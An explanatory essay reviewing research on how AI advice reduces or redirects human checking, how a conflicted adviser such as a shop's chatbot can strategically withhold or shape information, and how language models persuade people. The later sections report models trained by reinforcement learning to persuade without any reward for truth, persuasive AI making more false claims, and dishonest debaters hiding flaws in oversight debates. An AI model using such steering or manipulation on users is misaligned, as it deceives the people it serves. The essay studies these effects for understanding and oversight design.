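This kind of harm can't occur when there are only two possible states, because the person never settles for less certainty than they would have accepted without the AI. Suppose a doctor is choosing between pneumonia and cancer, the stakes are equal, and she finds it worthwhile to investigate until she is 80% sure of one or the other. If advice leaves her 70% sure, she keeps investigating until she reaches 80%. If it leaves her 90% sure, she stops, and she is more likely to be right than if she had investigated alone.

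With three states, she can have more than one question to answer. In the treatment example, her tests helped show whether a patient's condition was severe and, if it wasn't, whether the patient could benefit from treatment. The AI answered only the first question, but its answer removed most of her reason to investigate the second.

*Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) showed that a machine's prediction never lowers decision quality in the simplest setting, with two states, two options, equal stakes and entropy costs. Chen and colleagues extend the result to any two-state problem, however many options it has and whatever the payoffs, and show that it doesn't extend to problems with more states. Their general condition concerns a graph of decision quality against the belief a person starts from. No advice can do harm if the graph is convex, meaning that a straight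 line between any two points on it never runs below it, but some advice will if it isn't.

Advice can also increase effort. In the summary of an earlier version of the paper, Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2020) report that even highly accurate machine input can make people think harder, and that this happens when they are most constrained, for instance by time pressure. Suppose a rushed doctor choosing between pneumonia and cancer investigates only if she is less than 60% sure of her diagnosis. If she starts out 75% sure of pneumonia, she acts at once. If an AI that is right 73% of the time then recommends cancer, her confidence in pneumonia falls to 53%, and she has a reason to investigate.

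### Attention drawn to routine cases

Advice can also redirect effort without ending it. In another example from Chen and colleagues, a person sorts cases into three urgent categories and one routine category. Sorting an urgent case correctly is worth 30, and a routine case 5. Investigating takes a lot of effort, so she makes many mistakes. Without AI, she ignores the routine category and spends her effort telling the urgent ones apart.

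The AI then gives her a rough indication. For four cases in five, it raises the probability that the case is routine from 62% to 70%, and for the rest it lowers it to 30%. After the first message, she labels about 85% of cases routine and does much less to distinguish the urgent categories. Using the model's probabilities, the results for 1,000 cases are:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
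| Urgent cases sorted correctly, out of 380 | 153 | 72 |
| Routine cases sorted correctly, out of 620 | 0 | 480 |
| Total value of correct decisions | 4,594 | 4,567 |

Chen and colleagues call this attention dilution. Total value falls by only 0.6% and the share of cases sorted correctly rises from 15% to 55%, but the number of urgent cases sorted correctly falls by more than half. An evaluation that counted every correct answer equally would show a large improvement despite the fall in urgent cases sorted correctly.

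In sorting problems with entropy costs, this harm can occur only when there are at least four categories and some matter more than others. When all categories matter equally, effort cannot shift from a more important category to a less important one. Chen and colleagues recommend that organisations measure accuracy separately for each category and log follow-up tests, searches and reviews of records as well as final decisions.

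### More informative and clearer advice

Making the AI more informative eventually solves the problem, but decision quality can fall first. If the hospital in the treatment example introduces its system gradually, decision quality falls from 0.364 to 0.332 when the AI identifies severe cases for a random half of patients, and to 0.300 when it does so for all of them.

A later version tells the doctor the exact condition of some patients, but still only whether the others' condition is severe. Decision quality doesn't get back to 0.364 until the AI gives the exact condition of about 21% of patients, and it reaches 0.600, the highest possible, when the AI does so for everyone. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever some piece of advice does harm, there is a path like this one, along which advice becomes steadily more informative while decisions get worse and then better. Researchers who ran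 a pilot study early on the path would wrongly conclude that the technology was useless, and those who compared only the two ends would miss the harm in between.

Making advice easier to read can do harm in the same way. Suppose the doctor needs more effort to get each unit of information from the AI's output than from her own tests. She will ignore the AI, and decision quality will stay at 0.364. If a new display makes the output effortless to read, she will use it and stop testing, and decision quality will fall to 0.300. When reading the output takes an intermediate amount of effort, the outcome can be worse than at either extreme. In a numerical example with different payoffs, the person extracts only part of the AI's information, but that is enough to discourage her from investigating.

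The medical students who read GPT-4o's explanations became more certain than the advice justified. In the model, a clear explanation could reduce checking even among people who gave it exactly the right weight, which is another reason to be careful with explanations.

### Time and searches after AI advice

Researchers have to record what people do between seeing the advice and deciding to find out whether real people check less. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment that did this. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. They could use outside sources, and each screen included a link to a Google search. For some statements, they also saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that the statement was true.

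In the main comparison, 2,000 people judged 40 statements each, with the amount of AI help varying from one group of eight statements to the next:

| | Without GPT-4o's estimate | With the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Reported using an outside source | 69.4% | 63.0% |
| Clicked the search link | 41.8% | 37.2% |
| Average time per statement | 48.3 seconds | 44.6 seconds |
| Correct answers | 68.9% | 72.3% |

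People checked less and were right more often. They cut back most when a check was least likely to change their answer. They spent 7.0 seconds less per statement when GPT-4o put the probability above 75%, but only 1.0 second less when it was between 25% and 75%.

The researchers also estimated how much worse people's own information became. On average, it would have led to the right answer only 0.1 percentage points less often, but the loss was 2.7 points when GPT-4o was confident that a statement was false. These estimates assume that time, clicks and reported use of sources capture all the relevant effort.

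The result is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out the harm in the treatment example. Each statement in this experiment is either true or false, and Chen and colleagues' theorem implies that when there are only two states, advice can't harm people who reason well, however much less they check. A test of concentrated shutdown would need at least three states and an AI that settles only part of the question.

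Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which crowding out was stronger. More precise AI assessments reduced people's effort by nearly 40%, which outweighed the benefit of better advice, so people were more accurate overall with a less precise AI.

The fact-checkers' mistakes were mainly in how they used what they found. When GPT-4o's estimate was above 69% or below 33%, they would have been right more often if they had followed it. Ideal reasoning would have raised accuracy by an estimated 2.2 points, and removing people's overconfidence in their own information would have achieved 1.7 of those points. Correcting the weight they gave the AI would have added only 0.1. By contrast, the radiologists described earlier seemed to underweight the AI more than they overrated themselves.

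More checking doesn't guarantee a better result. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), people checked facts with an AI that divided the work into steps. They made some effort to check the intermediate steps and supporting documents, but their average accuracy was 66%, compared with 70% for the AI alone.

Agarwal and colleagues' best arrangement let GPT-4o decide the cases where it was confident and left the uncertain ones to people, who still saw its estimate. Accuracy rose to 74.9%, and human time per statement, averaged over all statements, fell by more than half. The benefit came from directing people's attention to cases where they could improve on the AI's answer. Better systems leave fewer such cases. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model that got 86.4% of a sample right with web access, Agarwal and colleagues predict that the best arrangement would send people 13.9% of statements,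 down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. Human judgement would then raise accuracy by about 0.4 points over the AI alone.

### Explanations people prefer not to see

People sometimes decline information for reasons other than effort. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender. They decided how to allocate a real, interest-free $10,000 loan between two unemployed borrowers, one whom an AI had classified as low risk and one as high risk (Harvard Business School AI Institute, *Explanations on Mute*). About 80% chose to see the AI's prediction, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when one was available.

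Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than others to look at the prediction and more likely to avoid the explanation, especially if they knew the explanation could involve race and gender. In one version of the study that drew attention to fairness, this group skipped explanations about 10 percentage points more often than participants whose pay didn't depend on repayment. The difference almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced the demographic ones.

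Participants avoided the explanations because of what they could reveal. A simple dislike of reading should have put them off the arbitrary details as well. When explanations showed that the AI had penalised borrowers who were female or not white, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, which could cost them their bonus. Participants who didn't look could follow the profitable recommendation without knowing that it was unfair. Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance. The basic rational inattention model cannot explain it, because a person in that model would never refuse free information that could improve her choice. To account for it, the model would have to include the discomfort that knowing something can cause.

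A second experiment removed the conflict over fairness and found a mistake. An AI had labelled a loan "high risk", possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay for an explanation that showed whether this was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent those years studying full-time for a professional certificate, and gave a price again.

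The private information should have made the explanation more valuable. Suppose a repaid loan earns $100 and an unpaid one loses $100. At first, the participant thinks the chance of default is 60% whatever caused the label, so she refuses the loan with or without an explanation. After she learns about the certificate, she lowers her estimate to 20% if the gap caused the label but keeps it at 60% if something else did. If both causes are equally likely, lending without an explanation earns $20 on average. With an explanation, she would lend only if the gap was the cause and would earn $30 on average, so the explanation is now worth $10 to her.

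Participants' valuations instead fell by 25.6% after they received the private information, and rose by 23.7% only when the researchers guided them through the reasoning. They may have felt that they now knew enough about the gap, and overlooked that they still didn't know whether the AI had relied on it. A doctor who knows about a patient's cough could make the same mistake and decide that she needn't ask what the AI based its diagnosis on.

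### Saving effort or making a mistake

Checking may fall because of a sensible saving, an avoided conflict or an error. These causes look the same in a hospital's records but need different remedies. The doctor in the treatment example doesn't need training, because she already understands the advice and the value of a test. She stops testing because she bears the cost while her patients get most of the benefit. If testing cost her 7% less, it would be worth her while to start testing some of the patients the AI had classed as not severe.

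Training or guidance is more useful when people misjudge the value of a check, as Chan's participants did. It would teach little to loan officers who avoided explanations but already knew what they might find. The obvious remedies for that avoidance are to stop tying officers' pay to repayment alone or to make the explanation a fixed part of the process.

Varying the reward for a correct decision can help show whether people skip checks to save effort or by mistake. Higher pay reduced overreliance in the maze experiments, which suggests that people had been saving effort. If people still skipped an easy, useful check when they stood to lose a lot from a wrong decision, a mistake would be the more likely explanation.

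### Requiring people to think first

In a 2021 experiment on cognitive forcing, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefits were greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. In 2025, de Jong and colleagues proposed partial explanations, which leave some of the reasoning to the reader, as another way to reduce overreliance.

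The treatment example shows what such a rule could gain and cost. Suppose the hospital requires the doctor to carry out her usual investigation before she sees the AI's answer. She then treats every patient the AI identifies as severe and uses her own findings for the rest. Alternatively, she could see the AI's answer first and then have to run the same investigation only on patients who aren't severe. The four arrangements compare as follows:

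| Arrangement | Decision quality | Cost of investigation | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.364 | 0.244 | 0.120 |
| AI first, further checks optional | 0.300 | 0 | 0.300 |
| Own investigation first, then AI | 0.407 | 0.244 | 0.164 |
| AI first, then a required check of non-severe patients | 0.407 | 0.141 | 0.266 |

Both requirements produce better decisions than either the doctor alone or the AI with optional checks. Requiring the check after the advice achieves the same quality with much less effort, because the doctor doesn't search for severe patients whom the AI will identify anyway. She is still slightly worse off than with optional checks, so the hospital would have to enforce the requirement or pay for it.

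The comparison assumes that the doctor weighs everything correctly in either order. If she would anchor on the AI's answer, investigating first has another benefit that the table leaves out. The comparison also assumes that she really investigates. A doctor who knows that the AI's answer is coming has no reason of her own to investigate fully beforehand, and she can satisfy a form that asks for a first opinion by typing a guess.

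Having people record a judgment before they see the AI's advice could even reduce later checking. The veterinary radiologists who had to commit to a reading first were less likely to consult a colleague when they disagreed with the AI. Requiring a specific check, such as a test that separates mild patients from unsuitable ones, avoids some of these problems because it produces new evidence. But the hospital has to know what the AI's advice leaves uncertain to choose the right check.

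## How an informed adviser can steer a decision

In the examples so far, AI advice left things out by accident, because the system lacked data or its designers had not foreseen how the advice would change what people check, but a company that profits from a particular choice can leave things out on purpose. Economists studied advisers with this conflict of interest decades before AI systems gave advice. They call the informed party the sender and the person who decides the receiver, and they usually start with a receiver who knows what the sender wants and reasons correctly. How much the sender can influence the receiver's decision depends on whether he can lie, can only withhold facts, or has to follow a rule he chose in advance.

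### Cheap talk

In cheap talk, an adviser can send any message without direct penalty, and nobody can check whether it is true. Suppose a shop's chatbot knows how much each customer ought to spend on a laptop, and every amount from $500 to $1,500 is equally likely. The shop wants each customer to spend $100 more than she should, but no more than that, because customers who overspend badly return the laptop. If a customer believed the chatbot's figure, the shop would have the chatbot add $100. She knows this and would subtract $100, so the shop would have it add $200. These adjustments would keep growing, so she can't believe any exact figure.

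She can believe a vaguer message. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that in equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone, the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the truth. The chatbot could say "basic" or "high-end", and the customer would then spend the middle amount of the range that the word stands for. The dividing line has to be where the shop doesn't mind which word the chatbot uses. If b is the extra amount the shop wants her to spend and x is the line's distance above $500, then:

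x + b = ½ × [x/2 + (1,000 + x)/2], so x = 500 − 2b

With b at $100, the line is at $800. A customer who hears "basic" spends $650, and one who hears "high-end" spends $1,150. If a customer ought to spend exactly $800, the shop wants her to spend $900, which is $250 away from both. Below the line the shop prefers "basic" and above it "high-end", so it has no reason to misreport. The more the shop wants customers to overspend, the fewer messages they can believe:

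| Extra spending the shop wants | Most messages customers can tell apart | Customer's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | Any exact figure | $0 |
| $50 | Three | $126 |
| $100 | Two | $176 |
| $250 or more | None | $289 |

If the shop wants a sale regardless of what suits the customer, talk can't persuade her. Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, a review of these models, explains that if some message made her more likely to buy, the shop would send it to everyone, and she would learn nothing from it. Honesty becomes possible when the shop and the customer share some interests. In one of Little's models, the sender puts some weight on getting his way and the rest on the receiver's payoff, and he can be fully honest as long as the weight on getting his way is no more than a half.

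A sender can also be believable on one question and not on another. If a shop earns the same on every laptop, it has no reason to lie to a customer about which one suits her best, so she can trust its ranking even if she can't trust its claim that she needs a new laptop. A commission from one manufacturer would make the ranking unreliable too, but she would have to know about the commission to distrust the ranking for that reason. A doctor who did not know about the opioid company's payments to Practice Fusion had no reason to discount the software's prompts.

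### Selling to 60% when the product suits 30%

A sender can do much better if he has to follow a rule that the receiver knows. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses which tests and witnesses to use but must report all the results. The example's numbers also work for a seller.

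Suppose a product suits 30% of buyers, but no buyer can tell whether it suits her. A buyer gains $100 if she buys a product that suits her and loses $100 if she buys one that doesn't, so she buys if the chance that it suits her is at least 50%. Without advice, nobody buys. If the seller's AI system told every buyer the truth, 30% would buy.

The seller instead has the system recommend the product to every suited buyer and to a share r of the others. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it suits someone who gets a recommendation is:

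0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.70 × r)

This stays at 50% or above as long as r is no more than 3/7. With r at 3/7, the system recommends the product to 30 suited buyers out of every 100 and to 30 of the 70 others. All 60 buy it. They know the rule, and they know that half of them will regret the purchase, but at even odds they lose nothing on average by buying. (If the seller worries that they might hesitate at exactly 50%, he can make r slightly smaller.)

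Bayes' rule requires only that buyers' beliefs average to the original 30%. Here 60% of buyers end at a 50% chance and 40% end at zero, which averages 30%. The seller raises buyers' beliefs just far enough for a sale, so that he can sell to as many buyers as possible. The largest share he can sell to is the original chance divided by the chance buyers insist on, or 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 60%. If they insisted on 75%, he could sell to only 40%.

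The outcome for 100 buyers depends on both the rule and how they interpret it:

| Rule | How buyers read it | Suited buyers who buy | Others who buy | Buyers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend to suited buyers only | Correctly | 30 | 0 | $3,000 |
| Recommend to three in seven of the others too | Correctly | 30 | 30 | $0 |
| Recommend to everyone | Correctly | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Recommend to everyone | At face value | 30 | 70 | −$4,000 |

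Buyers who understand the three-in-seven rule are as well off as they would be without advice, so the seller keeps the whole benefit of the information. Buyers who take every recommendation at face value are much worse off, because the seller can then sell to all 100 by recommending the product to everyone.

A market will usually contain both kinds of buyer. If the seller can't tell them apart, recommending to everyone sells only to the credulous, while the three-in-seven rule sells to 60% of both groups. He therefore prefers the three-in-seven rule until more than 60% of buyers are credulous, and up to that point the sceptics protect the credulous. If a chatbot could infer from a conversation how credulous each buyer was, the seller could use a different rule for each group, and the credulous would lose this protection.

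Buyers could not detect the steering from a published accuracy figure. Under the three-in-seven rule, the system gives the right verdict to 70 buyers in 100, the 30 who are suited and the 40 it turns away. A system that never recommended the product would also be right for 70. Separate figures for the two kinds of error would help buyers more. The system never turns away a suited buyer, so its advice against buying is always right, while its recommendations are right only half the time. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove a general version of this result. Under the sender's best rule, a receiver who makes the choice the sender likes least is always certain that it is right for her.

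The seller's advantage also depends on the purchase being all or nothing. Little's analysis implies that if each buyer spent in proportion to her belief that the product suited her, every rule would earn the seller the same total, because buyers' beliefs average 30% under any rule.

An adviser can use the same technique to help someone. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (Dughmi and Xu, 2016) describes an investor who chooses between two stocks and cares only about short-term returns. Each stock is equally likely to be poor, solid or volatile. A volatile stock pays most in the short term and a solid one slightly more than average, but only solid stocks do well in the long term. If a financial adviser tells the investor both stocks' types, he picks a volatile stock whenever there is one and ends up with a solid stock a third of the time. Suppose she instead recommends the solid stock when there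 is exactly one and picks at random otherwise. Her recommendation then has a slightly better short-term return, on average, than the other stock, so he follows it and gets a solid stock five times in nine. If long-term wealth is the right measure of his interests, she has helped him by withholding information he would have used badly.

### Keeping to the rule

Even when the seller's system identifies a buyer as unsuited, the seller would rather recommend the product. If nothing prevents this, buyers will expect it and disregard his recommendations, and nobody will buy. The 60% result therefore depends on commitment, meaning that the seller can't depart from his rule after he sees the case.

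Kamenica and Gentzkow list situations where this is roughly true. American prosecutors have a legal duty to disclose evidence that favours the accused. Leading medical journals consider a trial only if the researchers registered its design before enrolling patients. A software company that offers a free trial lets customers see the results for themselves. Dughmi and Xu add that repeated dealings can have a similar effect, because a sender who exploits his credibility has less of it in later dealings.

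Little, however, thinks full commitment is a stretch for most conversations between people, and that models assuming it offer mainly technical insights. He does accept that a small chance of breaking the rule makes little difference to their conclusions. An AI adviser's commitment falls somewhere between a conversation's and a registered trial's. Its software can apply one rule to millions of customers, and an auditor could test that rule by posing as different buyers. But the seller can change the software overnight, and customers seldom see any rule.

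The result still sets an upper limit on persuasion, because Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication benefits the sender more when the receiver reasons correctly. If a seller's system persuaded 80% of the buyers in the example, some of them must have misjudged the product's odds, the system's rule or what the recommendation implied.

The best rule can be very hard to work out when there are many options with different odds. Dughmi and Xu show that in one such case, even calculating the most a sender could gain is intractable. This difficulty gives receivers little protection, because Dughmi and Xu also show that a sender can get close to the best result by solving a manageable problem based on a sample of cases.

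### Silence about facts that buyers can check

Some claims, such as a laboratory's test result, are easy to verify. A seller can leave out such a fact but can't safely invent one, which gives a sceptical buyer a good deal of power.

Suppose a laboratory has given each laptop a durability score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. A shop's chatbot can show a laptop's score or not mention it. If it showed only scores above 50, a buyer who saw no score would expect it to be about 25 on average. The shop would then do better to show a score of 40 than to hide it. But if the chatbot showed every score above 25, a buyer who saw none would expect an average of 12.5, so the shop would do better to show a score of 20 as well. The same reasoning applies at each lower cutoff, until the shop does better to show every score above 0. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good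 News and Bad News*, describes buyers who expect any product information that a salesman withholds to be unfavourable, and Sanford Grossman analysed disclosure under similar assumptions the same year.

The buyer forces the shop to disclose only if she draws the right conclusion from its silence. If she assumes that an unmentioned score is average, the shop hides every score below 50, and the laptops she thinks are worth 50 are worth 25 on average. If she is somewhat suspicious and assumes 30, the shop hides every score below 30, and those scores average 15. Whatever figure she assumes, the hidden scores average half of it. She could learn this if she found out the hidden scores afterwards and lowered her estimate each time.

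*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the prediction in a simple laboratory game between senders and receivers. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't seen, unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' expectations of how receivers would act were accurate on average and strongly related to how much they withheld, so they seem to have knowingly exploited the receivers' mistake.

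Silence is weaker evidence of a low score if the shop might not know the score. Suppose there is an even chance that the laboratory never tested a particular laptop. A buyer who reasons perfectly should then treat silence as a score of about 41, so the shop benefits from hiding any lower score. She can do better by asking the chatbot whether a score exists. If it must answer truthfully and says yes, a refusal to give the score is again a sign that the score is low.

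Sceptical buyers can't make a seller disclose what he never found out. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a sender who chooses a test, sees the result in private and can then conceal it but not fake it. If the receiver knows which test the sender ran, the outcome is the same as if he had to publish the result. The seller in the earlier example could therefore run only a crude test, which every suited buyer and three in seven of the others would pass. Even if sceptical buyers made him disclose every result, he would still sell to 60% of all buyers. To prevent this, a regulator would have to specify what sellers must test as well as what they must publish.

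### Buyers with little attention

Buyers also have to decide whether the advice is worth reading. The three-in-seven rule gives them no gain on average, so if reading the recommendation took even a minute, they would ignore it and the seller would sell nothing.

Suppose reading it costs each buyer $6 worth of effort. The seller has to make the advice worth at least that much:

0.30 × $100 − 0.70 × r × $100 ≥ $6

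The system can then recommend the product to only 24 unsuited buyers in every 100 instead of 30, and the seller sells to 54. The advice is more accurate because reading it takes effort, but buyers are no better off overall because that effort cancels out their gain. If reading cost $30, buyers would read advice only from a completely honest system, and above $30 they would read none.

*Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2024) studies a more general case in which quality varies by degrees and receivers differ in how good their alternatives are and how much effort it takes them to attend to information. The sender doesn't know either of these for a particular receiver. If receivers' alternatives cluster around a typical value, the sender's best strategy is to report quality exactly below some threshold and give everything above it the same favourable label.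 A shop's chatbot would describe the faults of mediocre laptops in detail and call all the others "recommended". Because the mediocre laptops are excluded, the label is useful to buyers, but they can't tell from it whether a laptop is barely adequate or excellent.

Dall'Ara also proves that, among strategies of this kind, the sender reveals more when attention takes a little effort than when it takes none. If the sender values attention for its own sake, as a media company might, the best strategy can be to use two favourable labels instead of one, which gives people more reason to look.

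All this assumes that people won't buy unless something persuades them. If they buy by default, as with a subscription that renews automatically, the seller gains nothing by informing them and would prefer that they paid no attention.

### Language models as senders

A seller who uses a language model doesn't have to work out these strategies himself if the model can find persuasive messages on its own. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, tested how well models do this. They took 475 cases from collections of human arguments on disputed topics. In each, one model tried to raise another model's support for a claim, which the second model reported on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The receiver was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. Its average movement towards the sender's position was:

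| Sender | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |

A single message had little effect, but larger models did considerably better when they could continue the exchange. They also varied their messages more from round to round, which Cheng and You take as a sign that the models were adapting what they revealed. The models most often appealed to evidence, credibility and the impact of the outcome.

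The researchers then trained an even smaller Llama model as a sender using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs. Its gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38. Its results also improved, from 1.34 to 1.67, against a Mistral model it had never practised on. The reward depended only on the receiver's final position, so the model got no credit for being truthful.

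The choice of receiver mattered more than the choice of sender. Even before training, the smallest Llama model moved the Mistral model by 1.21 points in one round, about five times as far as DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama-3.1-8B. A score on this test therefore reflects the receiver's gullibility as much as the sender's skill. Forty-five people read 149 of the exchanges and judged whether the receiver's changes of position were reasonable, but the experiment did not try to persuade them, which would have been a stronger test. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the comparisons between them are more useful now than the absolute scores.

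The receivers also probably did not behave like the well-informed buyers in Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory. Little explains that a receiver who understands the sender's strategy can't expect her belief to move in his favour on average, because if she did, she should already have moved it. If the seven-point scale roughly measures belief, an average shift of more than a point suggests either that the receivers began with too little confidence in the claims or that they did not discount arguments they knew were one-sided. In the second case, they were closer to the buyers who take recommendations at face value.

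### Competing advisers

A buyer who can't discount one-sided arguments herself may be able to rely on a rival adviser to do it for her. Suppose a seller's system has recommended a product to 30 buyers it suits and 30 it doesn't. Another company, which gains whenever someone decides not to buy, has a system that also knows whom the product suits. The rival's system proves to one suited buyer that the product is right for her. Only 29 of the remaining 59 are suited, so their chance of a fit falls from 50% to 49% and none of them buys. The seller's sales drop from 60 to 1. Against such a rival, he can't do better than to recommend the product only to suited buyers, which would have left no doubt to exploit and earned him 30 sales.

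This example assumes that buyers can do the arithmetic, which may be unnecessary when facts are verifiable. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that an unsophisticated decision-maker can still learn the truth if interested parties know the facts and have sufficiently opposed aims. Every fact helps one side or the other, so somebody will disclose it, and the decision-maker doesn't have to infer anything from silence.

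AI researchers have developed the same idea under the name "debate", which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a less informed judge decides which answer is right. Researchers hope that exposing a false claim is easier than defending one.

The best-known test is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Khan, Hughes and colleagues. Language models debated questions about stories that they could read and the judges could not. Each debater argued for one of two answers and could quote from the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Language-model judges improved from 48% to 76%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, presumably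 because the debater with the true answer had better material.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding and other tasks. Debate did better than a single adviser randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. Compared with the judge answering alone, debate did better when only the debaters could see the source text and could prove what it said, but the results were mixed when the judge had the same material.

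In real disputes, there is seldom a text hidden from the judge that would settle the question. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) asked people to judge factual claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many already had strong views. They judged more accurately after hearing two AI advisers argue opposite sides than after consulting one adviser. The benefit was larger for people with mainstream beliefs than for sceptics, so debate did not fully remove the effect of judges' prior beliefs.

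Evaluative AI, the two-sided format described earlier, did not improve decisions. Debate also presents both sides, but it adds an opponent who has a reason to find the weakest step in an argument and point the judge to it. This helps only if the judge can recognise the flaw once she sees it.

A dishonest debater can also hide the flaw in a false argument by splitting it into so many steps that an honest opponent knows something is wrong but can't say where. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a remedy in which one model breaks the argument into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The paper proves that an honest debater can win without much more computation than a dishonest one, provided that the answer doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates.

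Competition among AI advisers helps a buyer least when the advisers all have the same aims. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025), Collina and colleagues prove that a person who consults several AI advisers with different aims can do almost as well as with one that shares her aims exactly. Their main condition is that some weighted mixture of the advisers' aims comes close to her own. A customer who asks two shops' chatbots about laptops may meet that condition if one shop profits from expensive models and the other from cheap ones. If both profit from expensive models, no mixture of their aims matches those of a customer who should spend less, and a second opinion would make her more confident without improving the advice.

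## What conversations with AI do to beliefs and behaviour

A customer who distrusts a shop's chatbot can argue with it instead of consulting a rival. In most of the experiments described so far, an AI system gave advice once and people decided what to make of it. In a conversation, a person can say why she disagrees, and the system can respond to that reason.

### Answers to objections

Someone writing one message for many readers has to guess their objections. Suppose there are five common objections to a policy, each held by a fifth of the public, and a leaflet has room to answer two. At most 40% of readers will find their own objection answered. A chatbot can ask each person what their objection is and respond to it. An honest adviser can use what they say to correct its advice, but one with a conflict of interest can use it to pick the argument most likely to persuade them.

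*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared conversations with AI to written AI messages as part of three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Some participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a language model instructed to change their minds, and rated it again. Others read a 200-word message from the same model. Compared with people who saw no persuasion, the message from GPT-4o moved opinion by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10. The gap was slightly larger with GPT-4.5.

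Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, much longer than it takes to read 200 words. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of answering objections from the benefit of saying more.

### More claims than a listener can check

AI models are more persuasive when they give people more information. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models one of eight sets of instructions, such as to tell stories, to appeal to the person's moral values or to present facts and evidence. Models told to present facts and evidence moved opinion most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Models told to make moral appeals did worse than those given this basic instruction.

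The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the versions they tested.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments that changed the amount of information directly. They compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the political issues, researched them in advance and earned bonuses for success, but the AI still moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

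The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. The restriction changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. The restricted AI still moved opinion by about 10 points, so most of its effect did not depend on the extra volume.

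A typical 14-minute conversation contained 37 claims, or one every 23 seconds. If a person needed a minute to look up each claim, checking them all would take more than twice as long as the conversation. Participants did not seem to notice which claims were false. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had made things up, and false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot.

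Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people may take a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case. As with fluent explanations, this would be a mistake if the system could produce as many claims for the opposite position. They also suggest that more claims make a person more likely to hear the one argument that matters to her, and if she does, she could be right to change her mind. Their data don't distinguish between these two possibilities.

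### Accuracy and personal details

In the 2025 experiments, an automated fact-checker, which the researchers validated against professionals, rated 81% of the AI's claims as accurate. The share was lower where the AI was most persuasive. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Under the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were false, compared with 16% on average.

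The false claims were probably a side effect of the pressure to produce more facts. Telling one model to make facts up did not make it more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conditions, false claims also added no detectable persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. A company could therefore make a model less truthful by training it to persuade, without intending to. One training method in these experiments raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered accuracy by 2.2.

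Many people worry more about personalisation, in which a system tailors its case to what it knows about someone. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's first rating and her reasons for it, and in some versions also details such as age, gender and party. On average, this added 0.43 points of persuasion, and no version added more than 1 point. But the models without these details could still learn a person's concerns by talking to her, so the result shows only that a profile supplied in advance adds little to a political conversation, not that tailoring doesn't work.

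### Conversation compared with one-sided facts

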